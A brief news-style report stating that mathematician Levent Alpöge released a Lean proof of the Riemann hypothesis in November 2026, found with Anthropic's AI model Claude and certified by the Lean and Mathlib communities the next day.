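In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
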